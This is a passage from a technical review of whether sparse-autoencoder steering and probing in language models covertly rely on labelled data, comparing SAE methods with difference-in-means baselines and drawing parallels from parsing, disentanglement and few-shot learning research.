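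The mean reconstructions are (8, 8) and (3, 5), which leaves mean errors of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding up all three latents gives

$$2\,(1,0) - 1\,(0,1) + 5\,(0.6,0.8) = (5,3) = (6,2) - (1,-1)$$

as the identity requires. Keeping only latent 3 gives (3, 4). Measured from the horizontal axis, the difference in means points at 18 degrees, the full SAE vector at 31 and the single latent at 53. If latent 3 captures the concept and the remainder reflects accidents of the chosen texts, the single latent should steer better. If the concept is spread over all three latents, it should steer worse. Only an experiment can say which.

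Methods that use other weights satisfy the identity only approximately. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, weight a latent by its mean activation on the positive texts if it is more active there, and otherwise by minus its mean activation on the negative texts. In the example, the weights become 2, −1 and 10, and the vector becomes (8, 7), at 41 degrees. Latent 3 also fires on the negative texts, and this formula includes that shared activity in the vector. The approximation is close when most latents fire on only one of the two classes.

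### Does the dictionary improve on difference in means?

The algebra shows that the right baseline for an SAE steering vector is the difference in means from the same contrast set. Both use the same labels, so labels alone cannot explain a gap in their performance.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tested a method that sits between the two. They rank latents by the difference in class means divided by the sum of the two variances, multiply the values of the top $k$ by a factor $m$, rebuild each activation and add the reconstruction error back. Each activation thus becomes $x + (m-1)\sum_{j \in S} h_j(x)\, d_j$, and the difference in means of the altered activations is

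$$\tilde{v} = v + (m-1)\sum_{j \in S} \Delta_j\, d_j$$

With $m = 1$ this is plain difference in means. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 10 to 100, which add 9 to 99 times the ordinary weight to the label-selected latents. On Llama 3.1 8B the altered vector beat the plain one for all six concepts they tested. Their success rate is the rise in the share of 50 prompts whose output shows the desired behaviour. It went from 20% to 36% for political speech, but only from 28% to 30% for corrigibility, a difference of one prompt. The altered version also had more settings to search, with seven values of $k$ and five of $m$. If they used the same prompts for that search, some of the smaller gains could be luck.

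They describe the method as removing noise, where noise means the latents outside the top $k$. To test this, they amplified such latents and found that steering usually got worse, though in some cases it barely changed. This suggests that the label-based ranking separates more useful latents from less useful ones, if imperfectly.

Liu and colleagues ran a broader comparison on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, using three tasks. In the knowledge-conflict task, the model should answer from a supplied passage when the passage contradicts what it learned in training. In the sentiment task it should continue text in a positive tone, and in the detoxification task it should avoid toxic continuations of prompts chosen to provoke them. They compared four published ways of ranking latents:

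- Diffmean uses the difference in mean activation.
- SAIF uses the difference in how often a latent fires.
- STA requires a latent to differ in both respects.
- SpARE uses mutual information between a latent's activation and the model's behaviour.

The table gives mean success rates in per cent over five random seeds.

| Method | Llama: conflict | Llama: sentiment | Llama: detox | Gemma: conflict | Gemma: sentiment | Gemma: detox |
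|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Difference in means (CAA) | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 | **60.3** | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Linear probe direction | 65.4 | 47.6 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| SAE, Diffmean | 68.5 | 59.7 | **80.8** | 58.5 | 46.9 | **73.8** |
| SAE, SAIF | 68.9 | 47.4 | 73.1 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 72.9 |
| SAE, STA | **70.0** | 45.1 | 72.3 | 58.9 | **50.0** | 73.7 |
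| SAE, SpARE | 69.7 | **65.6** | 76.6 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 |

The SAE vectors beat plain difference in means in 20 of 24 comparisons. They lost the other four, all on Gemma's knowledge conflicts, by less than two points each. Both methods used the same labels, so the dictionary probably contributed something. The clearest case is SpARE on Llama's sentiment task, where success rose by more than 20 points over difference in means while the fluency score fell only from 4.37 to 4.26.

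Other wins are harder to interpret. Diffmean gained almost 15 points on the same task, but its fluency dropped to 3.98. The SAE methods also had a setting that difference in means lacks, $k$, which Liu and colleagues chose for nearly every SAE method from its own performance on these tasks. The exception was Diffmean on Llama's detoxification task, where they fixed $k$ at 100 because larger values made the model produce meaningless text, which scored as a success on the toxicity measure because it is rarely toxic. Their class-mean weights are another difference from CAA. A version with $w_j = \Delta_j$ would show whether the advantage comes from choosing latents or from weighting them, and an SAE with untrained directions would show whether the training matters.

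Selecting more latents did not reliably help. Liu and colleagues raised $k$ from 100 to 1,500 in steps of 100. Success typically rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and no ranking method improved consistently. In a separate test on detoxification with Gemma, they selected ten times as many latents as usual, and scores fell by between 1.4 and 3.3 points under each of the four rules. The baseline scores in that test do not match those in the main results, so only the changes within it are informative. The decline would be expected if a larger set brings the vector closer to the difference in means, which had done worse on this task.

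They also checked whether the ranking picks the best set of a given size. With $k$ fixed at 100, they kept the top 50 latents and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of these mixed sets steered better than the original top 100, so the ranking is not optimal. This doesn't show that labels are unnecessary, because the mixed sets were still drawn from the top 150 of about 65,000 latents in the Gemma SAE, as ranked using labels. Choosing the best of the 32 sets by its score in this test and then reporting that score would also be test-set leakage.

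Comparing decoder directions can improve the choice of latents without further labels. SAEs often split one broad concept among several latents with similar decoder directions, and a class comparison may rank some of these highly and miss others. Liu and colleagues start from the highest-ranked latents and add, at reduced weight, the latents in the top $2k$ with the most similar directions. This raised average success in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking rule, by 0.02 to 4.5 points. They used validation scores to decide how many latents to add.

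### Steering with one latent

When steering uses a single latent, labels can guide only the choice of decoder direction and its strength. The researcher cannot mix directions to match the contrast set. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared this approach with difference in means on Gemma 2 models, using prompts with and without an added instruction, or with and without worked examples of mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the SAE method lists the latents most active at the last token, removes those that are also common without the addition, and tries the rest.

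The SAE latent did better on the mathematics benchmarks. On format instructions, the results varied by instruction, and a latent's automatic description was a poor guide to whether the latent would produce the format. Difference in means made the model answer in JSON on 97.56% of prompts that did not ask for it. The three latents that survived selection all had descriptions related to JSON, but they succeeded on only 43.9%, 25.61% and 0% of prompts. For lower-case text, the two selected latents reached 91.11% and 92.22%, close to the 95.56% for difference in means, although their descriptions had no obvious connection to lower case.

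Xie introduces SAE features "in contrast to deriving a vector from behavioral differences". This contrast holds only for the SAE's training, because the latent was chosen using the same pairs of prompts that produced the difference in means. The baseline had the same labels, so the only problem is the wording.

AxBench isolates the effect of using labels to choose a single latent. Wu and colleagues steered with the same latents they had used for detection, which they chose using Neuronpedia's descriptions in the SAE arm and labelled texts in the SAE-A arm. A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For each method and concept, they tried 14 strengths, using half of the ten instructions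 to choose the strength and the other half to score it.

| Method | What the labelled texts determined | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | The direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Nothing | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Which latent to use | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | The direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Using the labels raised the SAE's detection score by 0.222 but lowered its steering score by 0.008. The contrast was sharper for the probe, which was nearly the best detector but steered worse than either SAE arm. Difference in means steered best of these four, mostly because of its lead at the earlier layer in each model. At the later layers it scored 0.178 against the SAE's 0.151 in Gemma 2 2B, and 0.158 against 0.140 in Gemma 2 9B. All four scored far below LoRA (0.615), which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, and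 far below prompting the model to include the concept (0.894).

A latent that detects a concept well may steer poorly, partly because detection uses the SAE's encoder and steering uses its decoder. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that a direction that separates classes well need not represent the concept cleanly, so they consider the decoder direction better for steering. SAE-A, however, ranked latents by the encoder's output. It may also have picked latents that respond to GPT-4o-mini's writing style instead of the requested concept, given the weakness in the benchmark's texts noted earlier.

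Morise found further evidence that the latents which best separate two classes are not always the best to steer with. One of its methods estimates how much adding a latent's direction would shift the firing rates of all the latents away from those seen in harmful responses and towards those seen in harmless ones. The latents it selected often differed little between the two groups. Of the ten most influential, six fired on phrases that manage a conversation, such as "It's important", with no direct link to safety. In a test on jailbreak prompts, the resulting vector had a higher overall safety score than the other steering methods compared, including SAE-CAA and the method of Zhao and colleagues. This approach is no less supervised than theirs, because it too starts from responses sorted into harmful and harmless, although it uses the labels to predict a latent's effect on the model rather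 than to find differences between texts.

AxBench's low scores are consistent with the wins that Liu and colleagues report. AxBench added one decoder direction per concept, while Liu and colleagues added at least a hundred, weighted using the labelled data. A weighted sum of that many directions can represent concepts that no single latent covers, but it is also much closer to a filtered difference in means.

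### Matching latents to forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen set out to show that AxBench had underrated single latents. They replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with the Stack Exchange tags described earlier and looked for matching latents in Gemma 2 9B.

Their matching score is the corrected F1 defined earlier, computed from the share of a post's tokens on which a latent fires. They set the reference share $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, the correction is then

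$$c = \frac{0.999 \times 0.01}{0.001 \times 0.99} \approx 10$$

so a false positive counts about ten times as heavily as a missed post. This favours high thresholds, at which a latent predicts a tag only if it fires through much of the post. They think this helps because users often leave out tags for topics that a post mentions in passing. A low threshold would make a good latent look wrong on all of those posts.

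They then discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and remove latents with a low output score, an estimate of how strongly a latent affects what the model writes. Only then do they make the cut to the 50 best-matching pairs. To steer, they clamp the latent, which means fixing its value at some number $\alpha$ on every token and leaving the reconstruction error in place. This turns an activation $x$ into

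$$x + (\alpha - h_j(x))\, d_j$$

so the intervention still moves activations only along the latent's decoder direction. For every pair they generate 20 responses at each candidate value of $\alpha$, from 100 to 575. They choose the value on three quarters of the responses, score it on the remaining quarter, and average over repeated splits. They present this choice of a separate strength for each latent as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had also chosen the strength separately for each concept.

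On several forums, the latents steered about as well as the LoRA reference from AxBench, which averaged around 0.6 on this model. They were still worse than prompting. A set of 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as low as the SAEs had in AxBench, so the improvement does not come from a general change in the evaluation.

Part of the improvement comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest the model understands simple labels such as "baseball" better. They took the LoRA score from AxBench's concepts and did not train LoRA on the tags, where it might have improved as well. The cut to 50 pairs makes the comparison more uneven, because LoRA was scored on whatever concepts AxBench had sampled.

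Easier concepts do not fully explain the results. When responses were rated only on whether the concept appeared, steering with the latents came close to prompting on the same tags, though it had not done so with Neuronpedia's descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen also gave both the selected latents and random ones their original Neuronpedia descriptions, and the selected latents still steered better. This was true even without the output score, which generally made only a modest difference. Matching latents to tags therefore seems to find latents that are easier to steer with, as well as giving them better names. It may not work for every SAE, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs.

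The result is good evidence that training without labels can produce directions that, used individually, make a model write about a recognisable topic. The labels were used to choose the latent and the strength but did not change the direction, so this is a stronger achievement for the SAE than a weighted sum of hundreds of latents would be. The result is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful for steering without labels, because finding these latents took thousands of tagged posts and ratings of many steered responses. It also doesn't show that a researcher with those posts should use an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen could have used the same tags to compute a difference in means for each topic, but they did not include that baseline.

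## What happens when settings are tuned on labelled tasks?

Before picking a latent, a researcher has to choose an SAE, a layer of the model and a way of reducing a whole text to one value per latent. A researcher who keeps the settings that score best on a labelled task is using the labels, even though none of these settings refers to a particular concept and adjusting them can look like routine engineering. In older fields that have measured the effect, a handful of labels sometimes changed the result a great deal.

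### How researchers choose settings

Published SAE studies show a mixture of habits:

- For the layer, Kantamneni and colleagues took layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because ordinary probes scored best there.
- For the token position, they read only the last token, as most earlier probing studies had. Karvonen and colleagues tried both the average and the maximum over all tokens for SAEBench, and kept the average because it was slightly more accurate.
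- For the dictionary width, Kantamneni and colleagues found little difference and kept three widths, from about 16,000 latents to a million, so that fewer decisions would rest on test data.
- For L0, they took the largest value available at each width, because it gave the highest average test AUROC.
- For the number of latents, they used 16 to keep probes readable and 128 for accuracy.
- For the steering strength, Jørgensen and Hansen went by a language model's ratings of the steered text.
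- The random seed is a setting too, although anyone who downloads a public SAE inherits it from the people who trained it.

In an appendix, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that choosing L0 this way was "a slight leakage of test data". They defend the choice by saying that they relied only on trends across many datasets, and that they could have given these trends to future users as rules of thumb.

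The choice of L0 favoured the SAEs, but the choice of layer favoured the baselines. They picked the layer for the baselines and compared only SAEs from that layer, so they would have missed any layer where SAE latents were clearer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer for the baselines was only slightly better than the others, which suggests that the exact layer may not matter much in that model.

The best L0 depends on the task. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted it as large as possible for probing. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise across their measures. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with SAEs whose L0 was only about 10, and found that a higher value made little difference. An L0 tuned on a labelled task may therefore be wrong for other purposes.

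Tuning settings uses less information from the labels than choosing a latent does. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs, with three widths and six target values of L0, or 126 combinations for each language model. Picking one of them takes about 7 bits, compared with 17 for picking one latent out of 131,072. These figures limit how much information the labels can contribute to the choice, but how far the score can move depends on how much the candidates differ.

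### Tuning by hand

Jørgensen and Hansen's method for matching latents to forum tags has four settings: the reference share $\pi_0$, the minimum number of posts per tag, the cut-off for the output score and the number of pairs to keep. Testing every combination was impractical, so they tuned the settings by hand. They began with plausible values, inspected the resulting matches, adjusted the settings to raise GPT-4o's rating of whether steered text contained the concept, and repeated. The tuning therefore relied on a language model's judgements as well as on the tags. The results were most sensitive to $\pi_0$ and the minimum number of posts per tag.

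Manual tuning is hard for a reader to assess, because nobody records every value that the researcher considered and dropped. To address this, Jørgensen and Hansen tuned only on layer 32 and on the forums for academia, biology, history, law, literature, physics and sports. They did not use layer 17 or the forums for chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics until the settings were final, so any success on these cannot come from fitting the settings to their chance features.

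Fixing settings before testing them on held-out data is a good guard against leakage, but the settings are still tuned on labelled data. The guard also covers only the settings fixed in advance. The researchers still chose a steering strength for each latent on the held-out forums, though they scored it on separate responses. The held-out parts share a language model, a family of SAEs and an AI judge with the rest, so they test whether the settings carry over to new topics and another layer, but not to another model.

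### A benchmark that guides SAE design

Tuning on a shared benchmark can affect SAEs used across the field, not just one team's paper. Karvonen and colleagues list tuning training settings as one purpose of SAEBench, and six of its eight measures depend on labels. The exceptions are reconstruction quality and a test of whether a language model can describe what makes a latent fire.

Its sparse probing measure uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The tasks include recognising a person's profession from a biography and the programming language of a piece of code. For each task, the benchmark picks latents by difference in means, trains a probe on them and records its accuracy on new texts.

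Other measures test whether a concept can be removed. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a deliberately biased classifier. Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so that the probe learns gender along with profession. They use a second probe, trained on gender, to find the latents most associated with it, and set those latents to zero. If the SAE represents gender separately from profession, the biased probe should now judge profession better on a balanced set of biographies. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

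$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the biased probe, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the removal, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If these were 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the score would be 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. It removes the latents most relevant to one class, such as dentists, and compares how much accuracy falls for the dentist probe and for the probes for other professions.

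The unlearning measure forces selected latents to negative values to make a model forget hazardous biology. Karvonen and colleagues try 16 combinations of settings for each SAE, discard those that harm the model's answers on unrelated subjects, and report the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among the rest. Because they use the same questions to choose the settings and to compute the score, the reported forgetting is probably somewhat exaggerated. Comparisons between SAEs are less affected, because every SAE gets 16 attempts.

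Labelled measures can change which SAE design ranks first. Most earlier work judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given L0, which needs no labels. By that measure, BatchTopK did best at low L0, and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features in a hierarchy, did worse. Yet for L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight measures, and all five use labels. The five were sparse probing, SCR, TPP, feature absorption and RAVEL. Feature absorption uses the first letters of words to check whether a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one fires instead. RAVEL checks whether editing latents can change one fact about a city or a person without changing others.

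Suppose a researcher adopts a Matryoshka SAE for this reason and then searches it for concepts that nobody has labelled. Labels for professions, product categories and spelling have still influenced the choice of dictionary. This supervision is mild, because labels about dentists cannot identify the latent for an unknown protein motif. At most, they favour a design that tends to keep concepts apart. It is unclear whether that tendency extends to unlabelled concepts, since, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, their labelled measures cover only a fraction of each SAE's latents. The advantage on SCR also did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, perhaps because that model represents the benchmark's concepts less well.

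### Real differences and lucky seeds

Labels can guide a field only if the scores separate better SAEs from worse ones. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this for six of the measures, having helped to develop SAEBench. The simplest test ran each measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, so that any spread had to be noise. If the five scores have standard deviation $s$, two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by about

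$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level. The factor $t_{0.025,4} \approx 2.78$ allows for the uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from only five runs.

| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
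| Sparse probing, original 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing, which SAEBench adopted from Kantamneni and colleagues after its publication, gives far steadier scores.

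The seed used to train an SAE also affects which setting scores best. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants, which differed in one setting, from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures that need no labels. On several of the other measures, including sparse probing with one latent and SCR with 10 latents, a different variant scored best for each seed. A researcher who repeated the comparison on those measures with a new seed would probably find a different best setting.

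With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, so anyone using them to decide how long to train would choose an untrained SAE. Karvonen and colleagues had already noted that their results break down at 500 and used 20 for their main comparisons. But in another of Chanin's experiments, SCR with 10 latents also fell during training for two of four SAEs. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs, which undermines two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs but not the other three.

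The measures agreed more when the SAEs differed greatly. Their average rank correlation was 0.44 in a comparison of two designs at two sparsities, against 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka variants. Labelled benchmarks therefore probably give useful guidance on large design choices and very little on small ones. When a researcher uses them to make small adjustments to an SAE's settings, the choice depends more on luck than on supervision from the labels, and that luck inflates the winning score if the researcher reports it. Later work can inherit the error, because it tends to build on whichever variant won.

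### What tuning contributed to unsupervised parsers

None of this measures how much of an SAE's final score comes from tuning. The best measurement of that kind comes from the parsing study by Shi and colleagues described earlier. Without labels, they tuned each unsupervised parser on a quantity from its own training, such as how well it predicted text. For the supervised parser, they set aside a few of the labelled sentences for tuning and trained on the rest.

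The scores below are F1 scores on the standard test set of *Wall Street Journal* sentences. The first four parsers are unsupervised, so labels were used only to tune their settings.

| Labels | PRPN | DIORA | Compound PCFG | ON-LSTM | Supervised | Supervised, with augmentation | Supervised, with augmentation and self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 46.6 | 39.2 | 39.0 | – | – | – |
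| 15 | 44.6 | 47.7 | 39.2 | 51.5 | 42.1 | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| 55 | 44.7 | 47.6 | 39.2 | 51.1 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 61.2 |
| 1,700 | 44.9 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 52.0 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 85.1 |

Tuning on 15 sentences raised ON-LSTM's score by 12.5 points, PRPN's by about 2 and DIORA's by 1, but did not improve the Compound PCFG's, so no single correction could be subtracted from every tuned result. The benefit depends on how much a method's results vary between settings and on how well its label-free criterion already works for choosing among them.

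ON-LSTM's score rose by only half a point when the number of labelled sentences used for tuning increased from 15 to 1,700. This is because tuning uses labels only to choose among candidate models, and 15 sentences were enough to choose a good one. The supervised parser's score nearly doubled over the same range, so a paper that tunes an unsupervised parser on 1,700 sentences makes poor use of its labels.

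Two simple additions, augmentation and self-training, made the supervised parser competitive even with 15 labels. For augmentation, Shi and colleagues swapped phrases between parsed sentences, whether or not the result was grammatical, until they had 10,000 training examples. For self-training, the parser labelled raw sentences and a new parser learned from its output, five times over. The researchers also tried both additions on the four unsupervised parsers. Self-training helped all four a little, while adding the 10,000 recombined sentences to their training text helped three and hurt ON-LSTM. All four remained far behind the supervised parser.

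Shi and colleagues also found that vocabulary size, which few people had thought of as a setting, affected every parser they tested. The Compound PCFG scored much lower in their tests than in its original paper, and the only major difference was the vocabulary. The original paper kept the 10,000 most frequent words and merged the rest into one symbol, while Shi and colleagues kept 35,000. The choice of tokens in SAE work may be similar. Researchers often mention it in passing, yet pooling over tokens changed how often SAE probes beat the baselines.

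Shi and colleagues propose two protocols for later work:

1. Tune settings and choose models using only criteria that need no labels.
2. Use as few labelled examples as possible for development, and compare the result with a supervised parser trained on those same examples.

They recommend comparing methods separately under each protocol, so that a parser tuned on labels is never compared with one that used none. Either protocol would suit SAE research. Under the second, labels used to choose a layer or an L0 would count towards the baseline's training data, as would labels used to choose a latent.

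### Settings and seeds in disentanglement research

The closest parallel to SAEs is disentanglement research, older work that tries to give each factor in a set of images, such as an object's shape, size or position, its own coordinate. In a typical dataset, a program generates the images from a few known factors, and researchers need to know those factors to score a method.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models across six methods, six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. Regularisation strength sets how hard training pushes the coordinates towards independence, much as $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes an SAE towards sparsity. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. Differences between seeds often led a model with a poor setting to outscore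 one with a good setting.

They then tested whether people could tune a setting on a labelled dataset and use it on an unlabelled one. In each of 10,000 trials, they found the setting that scored highest for one seed and compared a model with that setting to a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the tuned setting did at least as well.

| | Same dataset, new seed | Different dataset |
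|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Tuning on one dataset gave little help on another, since a random choice would win about half the time. The benefit shrank nearly as much when the dataset stayed the same but the score changed, which suggests that tuning had partly fitted the settings to one definition of success. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) add in a shorter paper for practitioners, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that choosing a random seed remains a problem even with a good setting, because they found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without supervision.

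Locatello and colleagues argue that anyone with labels could train on them, and they give two more reasons not to choose models by their disentanglement scores. First, tuning on these scores can bias a study substantially, because computing them takes many labels or complete knowledge of how the data arose. Second, in many practical settings nobody could supply adequate labels, particularly for data that people find harder to interpret than images. The second reason applies fully to a language model's activations. In their own experiments, they fixed the six strengths for each method beforehand and added none after seeing the results, though they accepted that other values might have suited some methods better.

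A follow-up study, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), was more permissive. It found that a very small number of labels, even inaccurate ones, is enough to choose good models from a set trained without any. According to *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), 100 labelled images make up between 0.01% and 0.5% of the four datasets, whereas researchers often use as many as 10,000 to compute the scores. It also makes the supervision explicit by calling the procedure "unsupervised training with supervised model selection" and marking each such method with the prefix U/S. But the 2019 study found that using the labels in training worked even better than using them for selection, as was also found in parsing.

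### The hidden examples in few-shot learning

Few-shot learning means learning a task from a handful of examples, so claims about it depend on how many examples the researcher used in total. Perez and colleagues separate three situations that earlier papers had mixed together. In true few-shot learning, the researcher has only those few examples. In tuned few-shot learning, the researcher trains on a few examples but chooses prompts and settings using a large labelled set for the same task. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the extra labels come from other tasks.

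These categories fit SAE research well. Picking an SAE by its SAEBench scores and applying it to a new concept resembles the multi-distribution case, while picking the layer and L0 by their scores on the concept itself resembles the tuned case. Perez and colleagues say that a few-shot method in the tuned case should be compared with a supervised method trained on all $|D_{\text{train}}| + |D_{\text{val}}|$ examples, including those the few-shot method used only for tuning.

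To measure how much extra labels help in choosing prompts, one study gave nine language models five examples each of 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces, with about 12 candidate prompts per kind. It chose prompts using only the five examples, for instance by leaving out each one in turn and checking how well the model predicted it. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For GPT-3, the largest model, this method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. If the same examples were used to identify the best prompt and to score it, part of the shortfall may be luck. In a separate experiment, choosing the training settings of a leading few-shot method without extra labels lowered performance by 2% to 10% across eight tasks.

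Some of the papers that Perez and colleagues criticise reported using no validation examples. Perez and colleagues doubt this, because the algorithms were so elaborate that their designers had probably checked them against labelled scores during development. The same question arises for SAE pipelines with several thresholds and selection steps, so Jørgensen and Hansen's account of their manual tuning is useful even though it is informal.

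### Where the comparison with SAEs breaks down

Labels reached the unsupervised parsers only through tuning, so the 12.5 points for ON-LSTM measure the effect of tuning alone. In an SAE pipeline, someone usually also uses labels to choose a latent, and that step probably matters more. In AxBench, it raised the average AUROC by 0.222 with the layer and SAE held fixed. Isolating the effect of tuning would require comparing settings chosen with labels to settings chosen without them, using the same fixed rule to choose latents in both cases. Neither Kantamneni and colleagues nor Jørgensen and Hansen report that comparison, so the size of the effect in SAE research remains unknown.

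SAEs also face a stronger supervised alternative than unsupervised parsers do. A supervised parser must learn to produce a whole tree, which is hard to do from 15 sentences unless the researcher finds ways to get more out of them. A linear probe only has to find one direction, so an SAE tuned on scarce labels has less room to beat a probe trained on the same labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage for SAE probes at any number of examples.

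Locatello and colleagues also prove a theoretical result that applies less directly to SAEs. Take two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, each following a standard normal distribution, and mix them:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The mixtures are also independent and normally distributed, so a dataset generated from the $z$ factors could equally have come from the $u$ factors, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is real. Locatello and colleagues prove that such alternatives exist for any set of independent factors with a smooth enough distribution, and conclude that a method needs either labels or built-in assumptions. An SAE has a built-in assumption that only a few latents are active at once. If the true factors are usually zero, a mixture of them is non-zero more often, so the sparsity penalty favours the original factors.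 The SAE's decoder is also linear, and some results show that independent, non-normal factors can be recovered from linear mixtures.

The random seed matters as well as sparsity. In the title of a 2026 paper that Jørgensen and Hansen cite, Paulo and Belrose state that SAEs "trained on the same data learn different features". The choice of seed can therefore change which concepts have a latent at all. A researcher who trains several SAEs with different seeds and keeps the one with the best latent for a labelled concept is using the labels to choose the seed.

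The labels also cover much less of what an SAE is supposed to find than they do in disentanglement or parsing. A disentanglement dataset comes with every factor that generated it, and a treebank gives a complete tree for each sentence, though Shi and colleagues warn that an unsupervised parser may produce good parses that merely differ from the treebank's conventions. Nobody has a full list of a language model's concepts, and the labelled ones are those that people had already thought to name. Tuning an SAE on them could raise the benchmark score by improving its latents for professions and programming languages, while making its latents for unnamed concepts worse.

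## Do contrast pairs carry labels?

Some methods use no labels at any step but run on data that someone has already sorted or paired by the concept. How much the sorting or pairing reveals about the concept depends on what else varies in the data.

### What principal component analysis returns

Principal component analysis (PCA), described earlier, picks the direction $w$ of length one with the highest variance:

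$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)$$

Suppose each activation is a sum of independent features with directions at right angles to each other. The first principal component from PCA is then the direction of the feature with the largest variance. In a mixed collection of texts where topic has a variance of 9, language 4 and truth 1, PCA returns topic. If a researcher keeps only English sentences about geography, half of them true and half false, language and topic hardly vary, and PCA returns truth. PCA uses no labels in either case, but the researcher had to know which sentences were true to choose equal numbers of true and false ones.

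Two methods tested in AxBench show how weak this effect can be. Wu and colleagues ran PCA only on texts containing the concept, so the concept's presence could vary from token to token but not from text to text. PCA had a mean AUROC of 0.652. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) takes differences between random pairs of activations, scales each difference to length one, and runs PCA on the results. It scored 0.712, still far below difference in means.

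Random pairing adds no information about the concept. If two activations are independent draws from a set with covariance $\Sigma$, their difference has covariance $2\Sigma$, which has the same top direction. LAT is therefore PCA on the whole set, apart from the scaling. Labels could help only through the choice of texts in that set, and Wu and colleagues found that restricting it to the positive texts made no significant difference for either LAT or PCA.

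Matched pairs are much more informative. If two texts differ in one concept but share their topic, language and style, subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what they share. PCA on the differences then mostly picks up the concept.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used matched pairs to look for a direction that represents truth. They wanted their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), to work even where a model's output is false and people cannot check it.

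For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text $x^+$ that answers yes and one text $x^-$ that answers no. Exactly one of them is true, and the researcher need not know which. The model's activations for the two texts, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$, differ most obviously because one text ends in "yes" and the other in "no". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of each group:

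$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

A linear probe turns the normalised activations into probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

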